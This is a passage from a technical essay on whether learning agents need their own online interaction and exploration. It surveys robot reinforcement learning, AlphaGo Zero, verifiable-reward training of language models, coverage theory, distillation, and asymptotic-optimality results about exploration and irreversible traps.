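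The model, also called $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, and then on demonstrations of one particular task. After that, the company repeated three steps one or more times:

1. The robot tried the task, and people recorded whether each attempt succeeded. Sometimes an operator took over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learned from all the data so far to predict how long the robot would need to finish.
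3. The model trained on all the data again, with each action labelled according to whether it had brought the robot closer to success than expected.

To see how the labels work, suppose the second network expects a robot to need another 100 steps to fold a shirt. Ten steps later, it expects 70 more. The robot has used 10 steps to make 30 steps' worth of progress, so its actions were 20 steps better than expected. In general, this advantage is

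$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+n}) - V(o_t),$$

where $V(o)$ is the predicted future reward when the robot sees $o$. With a reward of −1 for each step, the example gives −10 − 70 + 100 = 20. The model learns what both good and bad actions look like, and in use it receives the label for good ones.

On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the amount of work the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. They also assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

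Both figures are ratios, so the robots must already have succeeded at these tasks some of the time after learning from demonstrations. Practice may mainly have made them faster. If a robot's failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, it succeeds only 12.5% more often, so to double its throughput it must also make attempts about 1.8 times as fast. The result supports the weaker sense of the second claim, that a robot without its own experience would need much more data or effort to become reliable.

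It doesn't measure exactly what the robots gained by acting for themselves, because the full method also uses corrections from human operators, much as DAgger does. Training within each round is also offline, since the robot collects a batch of data and the model then learns from everything stored so far. A few such rounds are closer to the low-adaptive methods theorists recommend than to an agent that learns continuously.

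Amin and colleagues also argue that a policy trained by imitation can be no better than its demonstrations. This limit applies to imitation but not to all offline learning. Dreamer 4 improved on its cloned policy by practising in a world model, and $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ itself uses offline reinforcement learning before it collects any data of its own.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is a world model that can control a robot arm. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and then learned what a robot arm's actions do from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, it predicts the results of many possible movements, starts the sequence that should end closest to the picture, then looks again and makes a new plan. Meta reported success rates of 65–80% for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. These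 tasks are simpler than folding laundry, so the figures don't show how V-JEPA 2 compares with $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$.

### Why Go was a special case

Go is the best-known case of a program doing better without human records. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), began by imitating people. A network trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs and professionals learned to predict the human's next move 57% of the time. After further training against earlier versions of itself, the network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human games. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

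AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. They also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program beat it within its first day of training.

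AlphaGo Zero's results show that human records can be unnecessary and that imitation can leave a program well below what is possible. They don't show that an agent has to gather information from the world, because AlphaGo Zero was given the rules. It could work out exactly where every legal move led and who had won each finished game, so in principle planning alone would have been enough. Its games were online learning in the sense that its own moves produced the training data, but they added no information about Go that didn't already follow from the rules.

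A perfect simulator also made practice fast and safe. If each of the 4.9 million games had lasted an hour, as a game between people easily can, playing them one after another would have taken more than 500 years. The program could run many games at once, return to any position to examine another move, and lose without breaking anything. Because it played against itself, its opponent was always at about the right level.

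A robot that folds laundry has no exact rules for how cloth moves, so it has to practise in the real world or in a model learned from data. In a learned model, it may find a quick way to fold a shirt that works only because of an error in the model. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem, because any winning move it found in its simulator would also win in a real game.

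## What does online reinforcement learning add to a pretrained language model?

When a language model practises mathematics, a program can check its final answers, so its practice is more like AlphaGo Zero's than a laundry robot's. But AlphaGo Zero started from random play, while the language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Researchers disagree about how much the practice adds to what the model learned from that writing.

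### How the training works

When a program can check the answers, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm, GRPO, repeats five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$, which gives the advantage $\hat A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma_r$.
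4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model goes on to new problems.

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero (a tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero), and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If it succeeds once per million attempts, the chance is 0.0016%.

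This training is online because the model learns from its own answers, and each update changes the answers it gives next. As in the earlier chatbot example, it usually doesn't involve active exploration. Evidence from it therefore bears on the second claim, that the agent itself must interact, but hardly at all on the third, that it must explore deliberately.

The interaction is also narrow. A robot has to learn what its actions do, but when a language model writes a word, it only adds that word to the text. The only new information the model gets from practice is the score. The hard part is finding a good answer among an astronomical number of possible ones.

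### An answer that turns up once in a million samples

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove how much this search depends on the base model. Developers usually want high rewards without moving the model too far from where it started, so the training maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

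where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away. The ideal policy under this objective, $\pi^*$, multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two policies:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

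This is the same idea as the concentrability coefficient, with the base model's samples in place of the dataset.

Suppose a problem has one good answer with a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the base model gives the good answer once in a million samples. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor for the good answer is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the target policy gives it 99.8% of the time and $C$ is about a million. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so the target policy gives the good answer about 2% of the time and $C$ is about 21,600. $C$ never exceeds $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, because no answer's probability can grow by more than this factor.

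Foster and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a standard online method with passive sampling may need at least about

$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

scored answers. In the example with the weaker penalty, this is a million. Methods that explore actively can make do with about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features that determine an answer's reward and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall. For 10 features and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. If an expert took five minutes to score each answer, a million answers would take about 40 years of full-time work and 10,000 about five months.

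An active learner can use fewer scores because most of the million answers are alike. Suppose the good answer has a feature that none of the usual ones has. A passive learner uses a score on every ordinary answer it writes. SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, draws many answers from the base model but requests a score only when an answer's features differ enough from those of the answers already scored.

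However, the model still has to write about a million answers before the unusual one appears. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for algorithms that learn about possible answers only by sampling them. When there are enough features, such an algorithm needs at least about $\min\{C, e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$ samples, unless it gets scores for a sizeable fraction of all possible answers. In the proof, only one answer is good, and the algorithm doesn't know which. It can sample from the base model until that answer turns up, or it can try different settings of the weights until one makes the answer likely, which takes time exponential in $d$.

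Active exploration therefore saves feedback but not computation. This is more valuable when each score requires a laboratory test than when a program checks the answers almost for free. In both cases, what the model learned from records determines which answers it can find in practice. A company could sample a million answers to one important problem, but it would take too long to find an answer that comes up once in $10^{18}$ samples.

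A learner can sometimes get around this by exploring in the middle of an answer. Suppose a solution requires 20 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. The model produces the whole solution about once in a million samples, as with random play on the 20-step lock, but each correct choice is only a factor of two less likely than it should be. Foster and colleagues prove that exploring step by step can replace the coefficient for whole answers with a much smaller one for single steps, under the extra assumption, roughly, that the features also predict how valuable an unfinished answer is.

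The results are for a simplified model in which training changes something like the last layer of the network. They also don't apply if the learner is shown the good answer, because one worked solution from a person or a stronger model can replace the million samples.

### Why online preference training can beat offline training

Many requests have no checkable answer, so companies also train models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The usual online method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model to a fixed set of recorded preferences, then the language model generates its own answers and the reward model scores them. An offline alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the recorded pairs, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs neither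 a reward model nor new answers.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF, although several researchers have described the two methods as equivalent in theory because both start from the same preferences and aim at the same objective. DPO needs global coverage, which means that no possible policy gives any answer much more often than the base model does. RLHF needs only partial coverage, which means that this holds for policies close to the base model.

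A small example shows why. Suppose the base model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. The recorded pairs contain only A and B, and people prefer A. DPO's training loss depends on how often the model gives A relative to B, so it can't distinguish between these two policies:

| | A | B | C | Distance from the base model (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.4 |
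| Runaway policy | 6% | 3% | 91% | 6.0 |

Nobody has judged C, and it may be terrible. If an online learner drifted towards the runaway policy, C would appear in most of its samples. RLHF computes the penalty for moving away from the base model on those samples, so the penalty would push the learner back.

People provide no new information after the start in this comparison, because the reward model is trained on the same records that DPO uses. The language model practises against a scorer learned offline, much as Dreamer 4 practised in a world model. Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid that trains on the recorded pairs and uses fresh samples only to compute the penalty. It did better than DPO at summarising texts and on general chat tests. Part of the advantage of acting online can therefore come from sampling the model's current outputs, even without feedback on whether they are good.

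Collecting new feedback in every round can also improve the data a model learns from. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse an online version of DPO. In each round, the current model writes a new batch of answer pairs, an annotator picks the better answer in each pair, and the model trains on the result. Earlier theory mostly treated coverage, roughly how well the sampled answers include good ones, as fixed, but in this analysis it improves during training. If good answers make up one in 1,000 of the first batch and one in 100 of the second, the second batch contains ten times as much useful data for the same effort.

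To come within $\varepsilon$ of the target policy, the online method needs about

$$C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{comparisons, against}\quad \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for any offline learner whose pairs all come from the base model, where $C$ is now a related measure of coverage. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 4,600 comparisons instead of ten million, without constants. The method doesn't explore deliberately. But each batch, including the first, must be larger than a threshold of about $C$, so an answer that appears once in a million samples is still out of reach of a small project.

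This supports the weaker sense of the second claim, that training without interaction requires much more data. But the offline learner in the comparison has to use the base model's own samples. Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that chooses in advance which answers to compare, so that they cover the features well. This sampler no longer depends on $C$ and is guaranteed to converge in two rounds. As with the glue tests, most of the benefit comes from choosing the data well and revising the choice once.

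### Whether practice adds new abilities

If training can only strengthen answers the model already gives, it might make the model more reliable without helping it solve new problems. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-(1-p)^k$.

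Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 11% and its pass@256 is above 99%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The base models for mathematics were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The trained versions solved more problems on the first attempt, but when the models had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva,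 a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods draw on reasoning the base model already has. The six algorithms they compared performed similarly, and they suggest that better exploration,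 more training or practice over many turns in an environment might extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

The main reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can solve some problems that the base model doesn't solve even with extensive sampling. Running the same training for longer doesn't always work. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose score on programming problems suddenly collapsed. The researchers got training back on track by making the current model the new reference for the KL penalty and resetting the optimiser. In terms of the theory, changing the reference moves the starting point, so later training can go further from the original base model.

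Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond* to test such claims. It consists of 181 competition problems at high-school level, each of which at least one small open model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. OpenAI's o4-mini or GPT-5 Mini solved every one within two attempts, so the problems are sound. The researchers then gave further-trained models 1,024 attempts at the problems that their own starting models had failed:

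| Starting model | Further training | Failed at the start | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL, version 1) | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | The same, for longer (version 2) | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1) | 99 | 21 (21%) |
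| Qwen3-4B-Base | Imitation of a stronger model | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Imitation of a stronger model | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Skywork-OR1's training kept the answers more varied than usual, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues think this extra exploration may explain its better result.

The smallest numbers in the table may be partly luck. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. Without any training, it would then have a 64% chance of solving the problem in the next 1,024. A second run of the starting models would show how many of the six to 11 successes need an explanation other than luck. Luck is unlikely to account for the counts of 66 and 77.

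Cai and colleagues tried to extend the range of problems a model can solve by combining reinforcement learning with a little imitation. They took five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used 256 attempts per problem to find the training problems each model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. A stronger model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the smaller model trained on those solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times, testing the model again before each round.

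On three sets of test problems, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. With plain reinforcement learning it fell by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, the new method solved 226, although it also lost 38 that the starting models had solved. The average for plain reinforcement learning hides a wide spread. It raised one model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 12.2% to 36.7%, and lowered another's on the MATH500 test from 73.6% to 55.4%. (The paper's details need some caution. It gives one trained model's pass@1 on MATH500 as 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another.)

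This is good evidence that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves within 256 attempts. It is weaker evidence that a model can do this by its own exploration, because a teacher gave each model a small number of solutions (60 to 103), specifically for problems where the model's own sampling produced nothing to reinforce.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics and used a second network to break its internal activity into thousands of features that people can interpret. Only about ten changed substantially. The features that grew stronger represented things such as arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas.

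Du and colleagues then added these features artificially to the untrained model. Its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The score counts only correct answers in the required format, and the share of answers in that format rose from 9.2% to 60%. When the graders ignored the format, accuracy changed only modestly. Du and colleagues estimate that adding the features recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of what short training taught this model was therefore how to present answers it could already work out.

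Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. But in a test with a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning corrected the answers to 29 GSM8K problems, all of which the base model solved within 64 attempts. These problems are fairly easy, so the test couldn't show whether longer training also helps with problems the base model almost never solves.

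### What pass@k can't decide

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. After 256 independent failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2%, and after 1,024 failures, that it is below 0.3%. Tests of this size can't reliably distinguish a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from one that never succeeds. Conversely, a success among very many attempts may not show ability, since, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random text would contain the right solution given an astronomical number of attempts.

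A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts for 64% of the problems. Lucky guesses help a base model more than a trained one because its answers are more varied. Reading the solutions, as Yue and colleagues did, reduces this problem. Using programming tasks also helps, because a wrong program rarely passes all the tests.

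A larger problem is that the result depends on task length. Suppose a job has 30 independent steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole job about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will complete the job about once in five attempts. Training therefore only strengthened an existing ability when measured on single steps, but when measured on the whole job it produced an ability that the base model would not have shown in any feasible number of attempts.

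"New ability" can therefore mean solving problems the base model can't solve at all, or problems it can solve only with more computation than is practical. Experiments by Yue's team suggest that for many short problems, the base model needs only more attempts and a way of recognising the right one. For those problems, this counts against the second claim in its strong sense. But a user who gets one answer and can't check it gains little from a model that produces a correct solution once in 200 samples.

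The experiments also cover a small part of the reinforcement learning that companies do. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematics problems with short answers. The experiments provide little evidence about much larger models trained for much longer, or about agents that act over many steps and see the results.

### Learning from another model's exploration

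The last two rows of the *MATH-Beyond* results come from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger teacher. The student doesn't act or receive rewards during this training, so it learns offline. It benefits from the teacher's exploration, as the young seal hunter benefits from that of earlier generations. If the teacher has found an answer that the student would give only once in a million samples, the student can learn it from a few examples.

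Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the models they compare aren't directly comparable, because they had different starting points and training. The models trained by reinforcement learning were also at a disadvantage. As their names show, they started from models that DeepSeek had already distilled from its larger R1, so they already had some of the gains from distillation before the comparison began.

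DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025) contains a closer comparison of reinforcement learning and imitation, using two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters each. The model trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt, while the model trained to imitate R1's solutions solved 72.6%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distilled models often solve a wider range of problems than their base models, even when both are allowed many attempts.

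Distillation is therefore one of the clearest counterexamples to the second claim, if that claim is about each individual model. It doesn't contradict the first claim, because R1 itself learned partly through reinforcement learning, and somebody had to find the solutions before another model could copy them. Distillation also can't help with problems that no teacher can solve, so a laboratory that wants to go beyond the best existing model needs another source of solutions, such as people, a search procedure or the model's own practice.

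### Generalising and forgetting

Imitation can also have side effects that online training largely avoids. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. In one task, the model learned to navigate city streets using compass directions such as "north", then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The starting model chose the correct move 80.8% of the time in the test. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

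The supervised model had apparently learned to produce compass directions whatever the instructions said. Imitating narrow data carries this risk, but imitation can still generalise. The agent in the five-variable experiment learned only by cloning, from more than a thousand causal patterns, and coped with new ones. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed some supervised training first, because without it the model didn't follow the required format well enough to earn rewards.

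New training can also damage old skills. Cai and colleagues list this among the risks of large-scale distillation when developers don't control the data mixture. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal trained models on new tasks by both methods. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less. The amount of forgetting depended closely on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by the KL distance on the new task.

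Suppose a question has two correct answers. The base model gives one of them 30% of the time and the other 0.1%, and is otherwise wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct answers that the model samples, nearly all of which are the common one. If training only removes the wrong answers, the model becomes correct every time and moves a distance of 1.2 from the base model. If a student instead learns to perfectly copy a teacher whose examples all use the rare answer, it also becomes correct every time, but it moves a distance of 6.9.

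Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to the model's training on its own samples, not to reinforcement learning's penalties for wrong answers. A developer can also train a model on its own samples with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model writes many answers and then imitates only the correct ones. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites findings that such simple methods can compete with reinforcement learning in some settings, and uses rejection fine-tuning as a strong baseline.

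Online data aren't strictly necessary for this benefit either. In a small experiment with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to what the network already tended to answer. A network trained on these fixed labels with ordinary supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Nobody can calculate such a set over all of a language model's possible answers, but sampling from the model itself is a practical way to approximate it.

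## Must an agent keep learning after it is deployed?

Most of the agents described so far stopped training before they were deployed. The fourth claim is that an agent's weights must keep changing after deployment. A weaker claim is that the agent must keep learning somehow, perhaps only by recording what it sees. Theory supports the weaker claim for the most general agents, but it also shows that exploring can destroy an agent.

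### Why the most general agent can never stop exploring

An agent that might be in any environment can't perform well from the start, because it doesn't know which one it is in. Theorists therefore ask only that it perform well eventually. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy $\pi$ strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of a class,

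$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big] = 0.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything the agent has done and seen before step $t$, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the value of continuing with $\pi$ from there, and $V^{*}_{\mu}$ is the value of the best possible continuation. Values lie between 0 and 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between these two values, averaged over time, shrinks to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become increasingly rare.

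The class usually contains every environment a computer program could simulate. Suppose that in one environment "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, and the agent has settled on "up". A second environment is identical until some later time, after which three "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 on every following step. With a discount factor of 0.9, unlocking this reward is worth $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, compared with 0.5 for staying with "up". An agent that has stopped trying "down" never discovers this. Whenever the agent stops, the class contains an environment where the reward can be unlocked only after that point.

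Lattimore and Hutter use an argument of this kind to prove that no policy that always takes the same action after the same history is strongly asymptotically optimal. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) then found a policy that is strongly asymptotically optimal for agents with a bounded horizon. The agent explores at random, and more often when it expects to learn more. Its chance of exploring shrinks towards zero, so the expected loss of reward from exploring does too, but it never stops exploring for good.

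Simpler random exploration isn't enough. Suppose an agent takes a random action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and something important is visible only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Over an infinite lifetime, the agent explores at only two of those steps on average.

### How a rational agent can stop too early

AIXI, the idealised agent for all computable environments, starts with a prior probability for each environment, updates these probabilities as it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It doesn't explore for its own sake. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that such an agent can remain suboptimal, and extended the result to any fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

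An example from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, shows how this can be rational. A safe button always pays 1/2. A second button pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second button will never pay, and a 25% chance that it pays from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start is worth

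$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

which is more than the 0.5 from the safe button, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the button never pays is now 102/103, and trying it again is worth at most 0.46. The agent never presses it again. If the button starts paying at step 150, the agent loses half of the available reward for the rest of its life, although it made no error of reasoning.

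*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's behavior can depend on its prior. For any computable policy, however poor, the paper constructs a prior that gives high probability to an environment where the reward is zero forever once the agent departs from that policy. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment looks exactly like the others, so nothing the agent observes can lower the probability it assigns to the punishment. In this construction, an agent that is 99% sure of the punishment will stick to any policy that it expects to get more than about 1% of the maximum reward. For example, it might keep using a rule that predicts one bit in three correctly, even though tossing a coin would get one in two.

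Such priors have been called unnatural, and the problem disappears in some restricted classes of environment. But a Bayesian agent that doesn't explore learns only about the results of its own behaviour. It has the same difficulty as an offline learner whose data doesn't include a certain action, except that the Bayesian agent could have tried the action and chose not to.

### Traps

Exploring forever is disastrous if some mistakes can't be undone. Asymptotic optimality doesn't count such mistakes against the agent, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation. If an agent faces two identical-looking doors and walks through the fatal one, it gets no reward afterwards. No other policy could get any from there either, so the agent still counts as optimal.

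Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either bring it about or lose the ability to do so. The event they have in mind is the agent's own destruction. The proof has three steps:

1. The agent must try everything. If some kind of situation keeps recurring, the agent must carry out every computable plan from there infinitely often. Otherwise it would neglect an environment in which one more try brings perfect reward forever.
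2. If destruction remains possible, there is a plan that causes it with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$ each time.
3. After $n$ tries, the chance of survival is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 tries, that is about one in 23,000.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it reaches a point where nothing it does could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could reach that point only by losing much of its power to act. A slightly weaker theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Both theorems assume that the real environment doesn't offer nearly perfect reward forever, although the three best-known agents of this kind try everything even if it does.

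One of the three remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) analyses an agent that repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. If the true environment is recoverable, the agent's total loss, compared with following the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than time. This is not guaranteed if the environment is not recoverable.

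The other remedy is to have a mentor do the exploring. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader asked why not simply use Bayesian agents and let them stop exploring. The reply was that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, so it could also use a mentor's help.

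Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a similar result for an agent that never sees the same state twice. It asks the mentor only when a situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on similar situations. Over $T$ steps, both its total loss compared with the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than $T$. The guarantee weakens quickly if states differ in many ways. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the loss grows as

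$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Over a million steps, leaving out constants, that is about 32,000 points for one dimension and 530,000 for ten.

These results make the strongest definition of general competence unattractive. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment has to keep exploring forever, which will probably ruin it in a world with traps. The third claim, that agents must explore deliberately, is then true by definition, but nobody would want to deploy such an agent. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard for generally intelligent agents would be. A definition that allows some failures doesn't require endless exploration.

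### A fixed rule that keeps learning

None of these theorems shows that an agent's weights must change. Cohen and colleagues point out that a fixed rule mapping histories to actions can behave one way after 100 steps and quite differently later. But the history grows forever, and a real network can take in only a limited amount of it.

Suppose an agent can press two buttons, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the other gives nothing. The buttons swap places at random between tasks, and each task lasts ten presses. Any policy that ignores the results of its presses gets an average total reward of 5 per task. A policy that presses one button and switches if it gets no reward averages 9.5. This policy never changes, but an agent that follows it learns which button gives the reward in every new task.

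Training can produce such rules for much harder tasks. In 2016 Yan Duan and colleagues introduced RL², in which a network with an internal memory practises on many different tasks. It keeps its memory between attempts at the same task and loses it when a new task begins. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts, so the network learns to explore early when that improves later results. After this slow learning in the weights, the deployed network learns quickly by updating its memory.

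This training was online, but it doesn't have to be. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recordings of reinforcement learning algorithms as they learned to solve many separate tasks. The transformer learned to predict each action from everything before it, across many episodes. Because the recorded agents kept improving, it could predict their next action well only by predicting a slightly better policy than the one it had just seen. With its weights fixed, it then improved at new tasks by trial and error, and it needed less data than the algorithm it had copied.

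This method copies the process of learning, whereas behaviour cloning usually copies an expert who has finished learning. Like the clone in the five-variable experiment, the network is a counterexample to the second claim, that the agent itself must interact during training. But the source algorithms had to interact to produce the recordings, which is consistent with the first claim.

In 2023 a DeepMind team took the approach much further with AdA, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on a huge variety of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. It adapted to new hand-designed tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players did, and again its weights did not change.

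Language models learned to adapt in context mainly as a by-product of predicting text, which doesn't always teach them to explore well. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025) tested them on choices between options with unknown payoffs and on noughts and crosses. The models tended to settle too early on the best option seen so far, and they often failed to act on their own correct reasoning. Reinforcement learning on such tasks made them explore more, so online training before deployment improved these models' exploration after deployment.

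### Games without instructions

The most demanding recent test of this ability is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, introduced it. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid with cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing moves between turns. The player has to find out what the actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

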